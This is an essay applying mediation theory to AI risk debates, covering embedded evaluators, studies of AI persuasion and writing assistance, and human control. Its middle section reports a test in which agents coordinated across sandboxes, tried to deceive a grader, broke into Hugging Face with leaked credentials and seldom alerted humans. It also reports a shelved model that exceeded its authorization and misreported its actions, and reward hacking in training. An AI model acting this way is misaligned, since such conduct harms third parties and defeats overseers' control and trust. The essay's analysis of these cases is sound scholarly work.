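An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

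Embedded evaluation is close to what Verbeek has in mind. The evaluators could examine a model while engineers are still working on it and learn how the staff actually make decisions. They would also judge what they found, which Verbeek counts as part of accompaniment when the judgement feeds into further design. He would probably want them to ask more than safety evaluators usually do. A typical test might show whether a model can attack a computer network. An accompanier would also ask how working with the model affects the engineers, for instance whether they read code less carefully once the model writes most of it, which would matter for safety too.

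OpenAI has stopped some of its work. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused one type of training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and held back its largest planned run of that type until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training had got around restrictions on internet access, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for public release in October, because in tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

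So AI development can stop, at least for a few weeks and when the developer wants it to. These decisions look much like accompaniment, because they came from people inside the company and concerned particular systems, and OpenAI attached a condition to resuming its work. But the condition was weaker than the one proposed in Leiden, where outsiders could check whether heart patients were doing at least as well as before. OpenAI's condition depends on its own confidence, which only OpenAI can judge.

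Mediation theory itself gives a reason to want firmer conditions. If moral standards change along with technologies, as they did with anaesthesia, people who work with a system every day may come to accept things they would have refused at the start. They may have learned something or just got used to the system, and it is hard for them to tell which. If they wrote down a limit beforehand, they can at least notice that they have changed their minds.

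Companies can also rewrite such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may have had a point, since a company that stops alone could fall behind less careful ones, but that is a reason for someone who isn't competing to set the limits.

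A hospital can revise its standard of care as people learn, without letting the supplier of an algorithm revise it on the day the algorithm fails. Limits on AI could work the same way. A mediation theorist could object that fixed limits ignore what people learn along the way, but that would be a good objection only to limits that nobody may ever revise. Accompaniers are well placed to work out what the limits should be, because they know the systems and the people who work with them, but they need someone else to hold the company to those limits. On 29 September six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so an auditor who found a reason to stop would still have to persuade the company.

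## Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from everyday harms?

Talk of AI catastrophe probably doesn't distract from everyday harms in the way critics usually mean. In experiments, people who read headlines about AI as an existential risk did not consistently become less worried about problems such as bias or job losses. Hardly anyone has measured whether such talk takes money, news coverage or legislators' time away from present problems, so that effect is less clear. Mediation theorists could make a better complaint, that talk of catastrophe affects the questions people ask about AI, even if they worry about present harms as much as before.

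### What the argument requires

The distraction argument became prominent in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how people assess risks in public debate, quotes their editorial and notes that the question of existential risk from AI had recently reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

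Talk of AI catastrophe distracts from everyday harms only if attention is limited, so that giving more to catastrophe leaves less for everything else. The talk must also be the reason everyday harms get less attention. If people neglect algorithmic bias because they find it boring, they would neglect it anyway. Finally, present harms must deserve the attention more. A fire alarm takes people's attention away from dinner, but it isn't a distraction if the kitchen is on fire. So critics can't show that the shift in attention is bad without some view of how likely and how bad a takeover would be, which mediation theory doesn't provide.

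"Attention" also covers several things. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time.

### Effects on what people believe and write

Mediation theorists would expect some of AI's most important effects to be ones nobody reports as accidents. In 2026, researchers measured two effects that may fit this description, one on what people believe and one on what they write.

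*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

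The AI systems seem to have won by writing more and responding faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. More worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

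In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. One conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and the experiments don't measure the cumulative effect. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the results show what AI can do for a campaign that wants to change minds, which is not quite the same as what happens when somebody asks a chatbot to explain immigration policy.

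The effect on writing is closer to ordinary use. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political questions. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or text, which the writer could edit until it was right. Writers edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time. They preferred them to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better.

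Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. The same writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and far more informative (by 23.4) when AI had helped them. They also seemed richer, better educated and more like one another. Most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers that this tends to happen, the warning did not reliably change how often they edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

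The researchers call these changes distortions because they treat the writer's own paragraph as the standard. A mediation theorist might object that people often find out what they think by writing it down, so there may be no finished opinion for the AI model to distort. That would make the effect more serious, because a writer who accepts the more confident paragraph as her view may defend that view the next time the subject comes up. Checking the paragraph only for false statements would not reveal this problem.

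### The argument as critics make it

People could be overlooking such effects for many reasons. According to the distraction argument, one reason is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing that their companies should regulate themselves. Companies also use it to steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians write their proposals about future AI.

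Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. They point out that executives also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. They think frightening people would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

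Their main example involving politicians is from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but allow that some distraction may occur. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think that a waste of effort.

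They are right that critics have mostly assumed the causal link. But their evidence is mostly examples, and we can't infer from a governor's signing bills on deepfakes what he would have signed if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so their reasoning warrants a careful check, though it holds up fairly well. Their reconstruction also has no premise about which harms matter more, so even if it succeeded, it would show that attention moves but not that it moves in the wrong direction.

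### What headlines do to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested directly whether catastrophic headlines change people's concerns. In three online experiments, they showed such headlines to some participants and compared their concerns with those of other participants. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

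One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, and another read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

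If talk of catastrophe distracts people, reading about it should lower their ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the changes Hoes and Gilardi report. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for that. Lower values are stronger evidence of an effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

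| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
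| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings went down. In May, participants who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The experiments differed in that participants rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June, but one drop that was not repeated is weak evidence of distraction.

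The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale. So the lack of distraction can't be because participants ignored the headlines. In June, participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which the researchers describe as no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

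The experiments have two important limits. First, participants read five headlines on one occasion, while the public has heard about AI and extinction for years. Second, the ratings didn't require participants to choose between problems. They could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas someone with a fixed budget must spend less on one to spend more on the other. The earlier experiments also included rankings and a petition, which are closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

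### Money, coverage and legislative time

A survey of the public can't show what funders, editors and legislators do, and the evidence about them is much thinner.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as talk of existential risk grew. Their evidence comes from 2023, and it doesn't rule out that those organizations would have received more without that talk. With the two studies of belief and writing, fear of catastrophe seems to have brought money to research on everyday effects. That fear helped to create the UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute paid for the study of belief, and three of the four researchers who studied writing are affiliated with it.

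This is only one institute, and its case also shows why counting grants would be difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues study persuasion because they worry about election campaigns and scams, but also about AI systems with the wrong goals winning over the people who are supposed to audit them. The grant therefore fits equally well under present harms and catastrophe.

News coverage would be easier to count. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's analysis of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. The analysis doesn't show what newspapers left out to make room for those stories. To find out, someone would have to compare how much coverage bias or surveillance received before and after extinction became a popular subject, and allow for ChatGPT having made every AI story more attractive to editors.

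Campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about both catastrophe and everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for advocacy organizations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, campaigners who want public support for stricter AI rules have good reason to bring up present harms.

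The California example suggests that legislators can handle both subjects, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bill on catastrophic risk took up committee time even though Newsom vetoed it. The best evidence that talk of catastrophe displaces other subjects is probably the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues find this emphasis unsurprising for an international meeting, and compare it to a climate summit that gives priority to global warming over air pollution. But misinformation also crosses borders, and the summit lasted only two days, so time spent on existential risk left less for other subjects.

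### The questions people don't ask

Mediation theorists can accept all these results and reply that the experiments can't show what participants would have asked about AI unprompted. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants statements about harms to rate, and people can rate a harm highly even if it would never have occurred to them. Talk of catastrophe might change which questions people ask about AI without making them less concerned about bias.

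*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. It draws on interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI system that kept suggesting how to continue, and on records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. Writers often stopped thinking up their own points and instead judged the ones the system suggested. Topics that the system suggested tended to appear in the final essays, and not only because people had accepted its sentences. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could always change the text.

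Stories of AI takeover may influence public debate in a similar way. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make takeover the greatest risk. People can consider such a story carefully, reject it, and go on worrying about bias. They may still never ask whose opinion they hold after a chatbot has drafted it, or whether a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to make up after a quarrel, as the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggest. This is only an analogy, because Bhat and colleagues studied suggestions that interrupt people in the middle of a sentence, which newspapers don't do.

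The persuasion study is a more direct illustration, because its designers chose an everyday effect and then treated it as a contest, matching AI systems against champions and reporting the winning margin. A mediation theorist would have been more curious about what happens to people who get used to a partner that can produce 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes. They might come to find their friends' arguments thin, or stop expecting to check anything. Still, some of the same researchers also studied AI-assisted writing and asked how it changes the way people appear to one another. That is much closer to Verbeek's kind of question, so working at an institute concerned with severe risks evidently didn't stop them from asking it.

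A larger problem with the reply is that talk of catastrophe may not be why people overlook everyday harms. People who concentrate on present harms also work from a list, usually including bias, misinformation and job losses, and they can overlook anything that isn't on it. The ethicists Verbeek criticized for missing the moral effects of ultrasound were looking for injuries to the fetus, not for a catastrophe. If everyone discussed bias instead of extinction, they could still fail to notice that AI makes people sound surer of their politics than they are. Mediation theorists therefore have as much reason to criticize ordinary risk assessment as warnings of a takeover.

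Researchers could test the reply with a small change to Hoes and Gilardi's design. After reading the headlines, but before seeing any list of harms, participants would write down what they wanted a public inquiry into AI to find out. If participants who read about extinction asked fewer questions about daily life than those who read nothing, mediation theorists would have evidence for their claim. If participants who read about bias also asked fewer such questions, the problem would be lists of harms in general.

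## Does the objection survive AI agents that act on their own?

The objection survives as an account of where AI agents come from, but it gives no reason to think they can't oppose the people who made them. During a test in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at another company, although their instructions ruled it out. OpenAI had trained most of them to be persistent, given many of them tasks that nobody could complete, and rewarded similar behaviour in training. Mediation theorists can explain much of how this happened, but they don't yet have a good way to describe what the agents did when they met a barrier.

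### What risk thinkers reply

The technologies Ihde and Verbeek wrote about do little without a user. An ultrasound scanner changes a couple's situation only when somebody holds it against the mother's body. An AI agent, by contrast, can work on a task with little human direction, sometimes for days. Once somebody gives it the task, it picks a step, runs a program or opens a web page, checks the result and picks the next step. If one route fails, it can look for another.

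People who fear a takeover can therefore accept that humans and AI shape each other and still expect some agents to become opponents, since mutual shaping doesn't rule out conflict. A system opposes people, in this sense, if it keeps working towards something they have ruled out, gets round the obstacles they put in its way, and adjusts to what they do. Water flowing round a dam doesn't meet the last condition, because it doesn't choose its route by predicting where the engineers will look.

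The reply gets stronger when we consider what such a system gains from a close relationship with people. Customers want agents that don't give up, so developers train them to persist. Companies want agents to work on their software, so they give the agents access to their networks. The agents have also learned from human writing how people check one another's work. These are examples of co-shaping, and each would help a system that had started to pursue something its developers didn't want. Verbeek's account of the relationship could therefore make the danger look worse, even if it is entirely correct.

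Whether systems behave like this is an empirical question. Verbeek rejected the idea of autonomous technology based on studies of particular cases, so a new case could in principle change that conclusion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), both published on 26 August 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models.

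The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It kept each agent in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. It launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95% of those later involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

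Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not let anyone in. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks found a way to leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and took on coordinating roles. The agent that had started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more computing budget left, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others.

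The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But in the reasoning text they produce before acting, they wrote that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers they had not reached through the specified flaw. They therefore held back from relying on this method and set about deceiving the grader, so they wanted to know how it worked.

Some agents thought that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold useful records of earlier tests. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the units that process the company's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running all at once, and investigators could not establish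 why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

The agents were trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never set up a check on how agents got their answers, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had on the first night.

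### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand the grader. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 had shown interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions was the main motive for about 30.

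The difference matters for the takeover argument because learning to fool an examiner is a more general aim than stealing the answers to one exam, since it works on every exam. 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in getting login details or computing resources that the group could share. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since such things are useful for nearly any task.

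The other half of that premise is that most goals give a system reasons to avoid shutdown. Here, several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large budget left concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This behavior fits poorly with stories about machines that cling to existence, but it doesn't refute the premise, which is only that a system has reason to keep running when that serves its goal.

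Many agents recognized that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get in), and the agent that had proposed it complied. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. None of them alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in roughly 1,300 transcripts of an agent considering it.

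This corrects a more comforting early account. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right about that, since at least one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but it was still an intrusion.

The investigators' percentages are rough. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis and had no time to check how those agents had sorted the motives. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and might have misled them without their noticing. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in independently,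 so the evidence that it happened doesn't depend on this analysis.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". "Major warning shot" seems fair, because long-running systems worked together towards something their developer had ruled out and got through barriers its engineers had built to contain them. But the incident can't confirm the forecast that it might be the last. The agents were working towards a passing mark, not power over people, and their attempts at deception targeted automated checks much more than humans. When Hugging Face cut them off, at least one interpreted the error message as a sign of an overloaded server and waited.

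### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra makes it harder for a sceptic to put the blame mainly on a research prototype running without the usual safeguards, because OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex before shelving the release in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorization without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

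According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also said that the new model was less "lazy" than its predecessors when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. So an agent's tendency to ignore limits is closely related to the persistence that makes it worth paying for.

The UK AI Security Institute had found something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated tests the model completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after testers told it that anything not listed was off limits. The institute adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized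 a simulation.

The shelving also counts against a fatalistic version of the takeover story, in which people have already lost control. OpenAI's staff found the fault before release and withheld the model.

### The same facts as a story about people

A mediation theorist would start the story in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the July attack while this first message board existed.

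Training also rewarded the agents for getting round restrictions. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to the original, copied it and got the reward, which made it more likely to do something similar again. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent took control of parts of the computer it wasn't meant to touch, changed the time and was rewarded again. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed one of the training runs, they found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

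The test also influenced the agents. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had let them work longer. They expected a strict grader because they had read the academic paper describing the test. So people's choices about scoring shaped what the agents did, even where the agents had misunderstood those choices.

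OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that it failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A mediation theorist would ask why the activity looked harmless. Perhaps an attack looks normal to people who are running a test of attacks. In early July, after the agents' activity had disabled a shared service, OpenAI found that agents had taken the service over. It closed that gap and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

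This reading helps explain why these agents broke in and others didn't, and who could have prevented it, which the story of a hostile machine doesn't. It also casts doubt on OpenAI's description of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", since much of what came together in July had been visible since May. But the evidence about how the behaviour arose in training comes from OpenAI alone. Nobody independent has confirmed it, because OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question.

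The reading is less useful to Hugging Face's security staff, who had to respond to the break-in. They needed to identify the intruders' goal and predict their next steps, and they could not have worked out which login details to cancel from a history of rewards in another company's laboratory. Hugging Face had not trained the agents or designed the test. Although OpenAI was one of its customers, the threat to Hugging Face came from outside in the ordinary sense of the word.

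Anyone who offers the mediation reading as an alternative to the takeover argument faces a more basic difficulty. That argument's third premise says that developers who reward good results in training may get a system that pursues something else. OpenAI's account of the copied software describes such a case. The more convincingly a mediation theorist traces the break-in to human training, the more she supports the premise.

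### Whether Ihde's relations have room for an opponent

Ihde's alterity relation seems to fit an opponent, but it describes only how a device appears to its user, as a quasi-other, and not whether the device opposes anyone. Mykhailov thinks AI challenges the idea, and asks whether AI systems are quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier machines. The Hugging Face agents opposed people without appearing to them as anybody, since the company's staff were working from traces of an attack and nobody was talking to the agents. A chatbot playing a villain appears to be an opponent without opposing anyone.

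The most detailed revision for AI is by Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, which appeared in the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*. Postphenomenologists usually draw an arrow from a person through a technology to the world, to show that the person's attention is directed at something. Galit Wellner replaces the technology with an algorithm and the world with a dataset, and turns the arrow round so that it points at the person. All four of Ihde's relations change:

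- Embodiment becomes "algorithmic bodily relations", as when a face-recognition gate identifies a traveller and refuses to open.
- The hermeneutic relation becomes "maximum opacity", as when a news feed shapes people's view of the world and they can't see how it chose the stories.
- Alterity becomes "her", the relation with chatbots and with programs that suggest the user's next word.
- The background relation becomes "background collection", in which algorithms gather and analyse data and the person is the least important part.

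Wellner goes further than most of the school towards treating AI as active. She says that users sometimes cannot resist what an algorithm imposes on them, and she wants regulators to prevent AI from dominating people. In a footnote she allows that AI might be "a risk in and of itself", beyond its role in passing on other risks. This concession is close to what people who fear an AI takeover believe. Her main proposal is more hopeful, since she thinks human and technological intentionality can work together instead of opposing each other.

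The reversed arrow still doesn't describe opposition. In one of Wellner's examples, WhatsApp in Hebrew suggests the masculine form of a word to women who have typed the feminine. If a woman rejects the suggestion, the program doesn't look for another way to get the masculine form into her message. The agents in July did look for other ways. The arrow is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish systems that stop when someone refuses from systems that keep trying.

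Most of Wellner's examples also involve an algorithm that serves an organization's purposes. The gate that stays shut does what the border authority wants, so the conflict is between the traveller and the authority, but nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in at Hugging Face. "Background collection" comes closest to describing that situation, because it puts the person in brackets, but it doesn't cover a person who is trying to make the algorithm stop, or algorithms that recruit one another.

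In a paper from the same collection, which Mykhailov summarizes, Luca Possati complains that postphenomenologists neglect breakdowns and proposes the term "anti-mediation" for them. The term fits the impossible tasks, which were broken, but not the agents, which were working too well.

Ihde's method may help the school more here than his list of relations. He varied a situation to see what changed and what stayed the same, and researchers can do the same with an agent. OpenAI did this after the incident by repeating the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds up, much of what looked like a fixed hostile purpose depended on the setting, as a mediation theorist would expect.

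The British tests of GPT-6 Astra differed by stating the limits explicitly, and the model sometimes ignored them. Risk thinkers worry about this kind of persistence, which can matter even if it is rare. In July, one agent found the login details, one worked out the first way in, and hundreds of others followed.

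## Is human control over AI a coherent goal?

Human control over AI is a coherent goal as long as it doesn't require a controller whom technology has never influenced. Nobody meets that requirement, and mediation theorists are right to reject it. But people can learn to predict, correct and stop particular systems, and they can decide together how far to let AI change their lives. Mediation theory is most useful here as a warning that relying on a system can weaken the judgement people need to oversee it. People who fear a takeover can accept that warning, and would add that a system might resist oversight.

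### An eye that the machine helped to train

Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with a program that marks suspicious areas and rates the risk of cancer. The program rates one scan as harmless, but she thinks she sees a slight distortion in the tissue and has to decide whether to overrule the program. On the ordinary view, she is in charge and the program is her tool.

Verbeek's work on intentionality, the directedness of experience, makes her position look less simple. In *Cyborg intentionality* (2008), Verbeek distinguishes three ways people and technologies can be directed at the world together. When people look through glasses or read a thermometer, the device mediates their experience. Some implants and drugs merge with the person so thoroughly that nobody can separate their contributions. In the third case, a device registers the world in its own way, and a person then attends to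 the result. A sound recorder picks up background noise that somebody in the room would ignore. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans leaves his shutter open for hours, so his pictures show only what lasts, without passing animals or rippling water.

The mammography program also responds to the world in its own way, through statistical patterns in the image. The radiologist looks at its marks as well as the scan, and she may look less carefully where it has marked nothing. If she trained with such a program, she learned what a suspicious scan looks like partly from its marks, so that training helped shape the judgment she uses to check whether the program is right.

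Verbeek goes further in *Moralizing Technology*, arguing that neither people nor devices are moral agents on their own. Two critics doubted this in a book symposium introduced by Selinger. Ibo van de Poel replied that even if a person and a device have agency together, it doesn't follow that the device has any, just as his own ability to think doesn't mean that his leg can think. Martin Peterson observed that the Matterhorn also gives climbers new experiences, yet nobody believes it shares in their intentions. Verbeek answered that he had never meant to turn things into moral agents.

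If only the pair of person and technology can act, it is hard to see how one could control the other. But in the same reply, Verbeek insists that people can take responsibility for decisions that technology has influenced, and that the distinction between people and things still matters. The radiologist can order another examination and explain why, while the program can't answer for its rating. So Verbeek's account still includes someone who could control the program, although not from outside the pair.

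### Freedom without independence

Verbeek also distinguishes freedom from autonomy. He defines autonomy as the absence of outside influences and thinks nobody has it. He defines freedom as a relation to those influences, which requires people to understand how a technology affects them and to get actively involved in what it does to their lives. In the Selinger symposium, Peterson compared this definition of freedom to Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because the word no longer had its usual meaning. Verbeek replied that he was building on Isaiah Berlin and Michel Foucault.

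Peterson's complaint seems unfair, since we ordinarily say that people chose their careers freely even though their parents and schools influenced them. But understanding an influence is not enough to make someone free. The radiologist may know that the program's marks draw her eye, but knowing this helps her little if the hospital's software always displays them and she has no time to look at the scan first. She would be freer if she could read each scan before turning the program on.

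Verbeek's idea of freedom therefore requires some control, because nobody can get involved in what a technology does without being able to change something. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman's proposal that people aim for engagement with technology rather than control requires some control for the same reason.

### Mastery, operation and collective choice

"Control" can mean mastery, in which a person decides from a standpoint unaffected by any technology. A radiologist can't have this kind of control. She has no unaided view of the tissue to compare with the scan, and her aim of catching a cancer before anybody can feel it only makes sense because scanners exist.

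Pavanini (2024) goes further in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*. Verbeek writes that implants and modern drugs have started to interfere with human nature. Pavanini objects that this assumes there was once something purely human to interfere with, and he asks how an antidepressant differs in this respect from a traditional medicinal infusion. Following the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, he argues that tools influenced human evolution. Once a group depended on chipped flint, for example, people who were good at making it were more likely to pass on their genes.

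If Pavanini is right, technology has shaped everyone who has tried to control it since the Stone Age. Mastery is then hopeless, but losing it is also less alarming. If technology's influence on us made AI impossible to control, it would make cars impossible to control too, yet drivers who get their sense of a safe distance from living with cars can still brake.

People more often want operational control, the ability to predict what a system will do, correct it and stop it. The radiologist has this if she knows what kinds of cancer the program tends to miss, if overruling it gets the patient another examination, and if the hospital can switch it off when it fails. None of this depends on where her standards came from. But her training may still matter in practice, because if she has come to see scans as the program rates them, she will rarely overrule it even when it is wrong, and being able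 to do so will be of little use.

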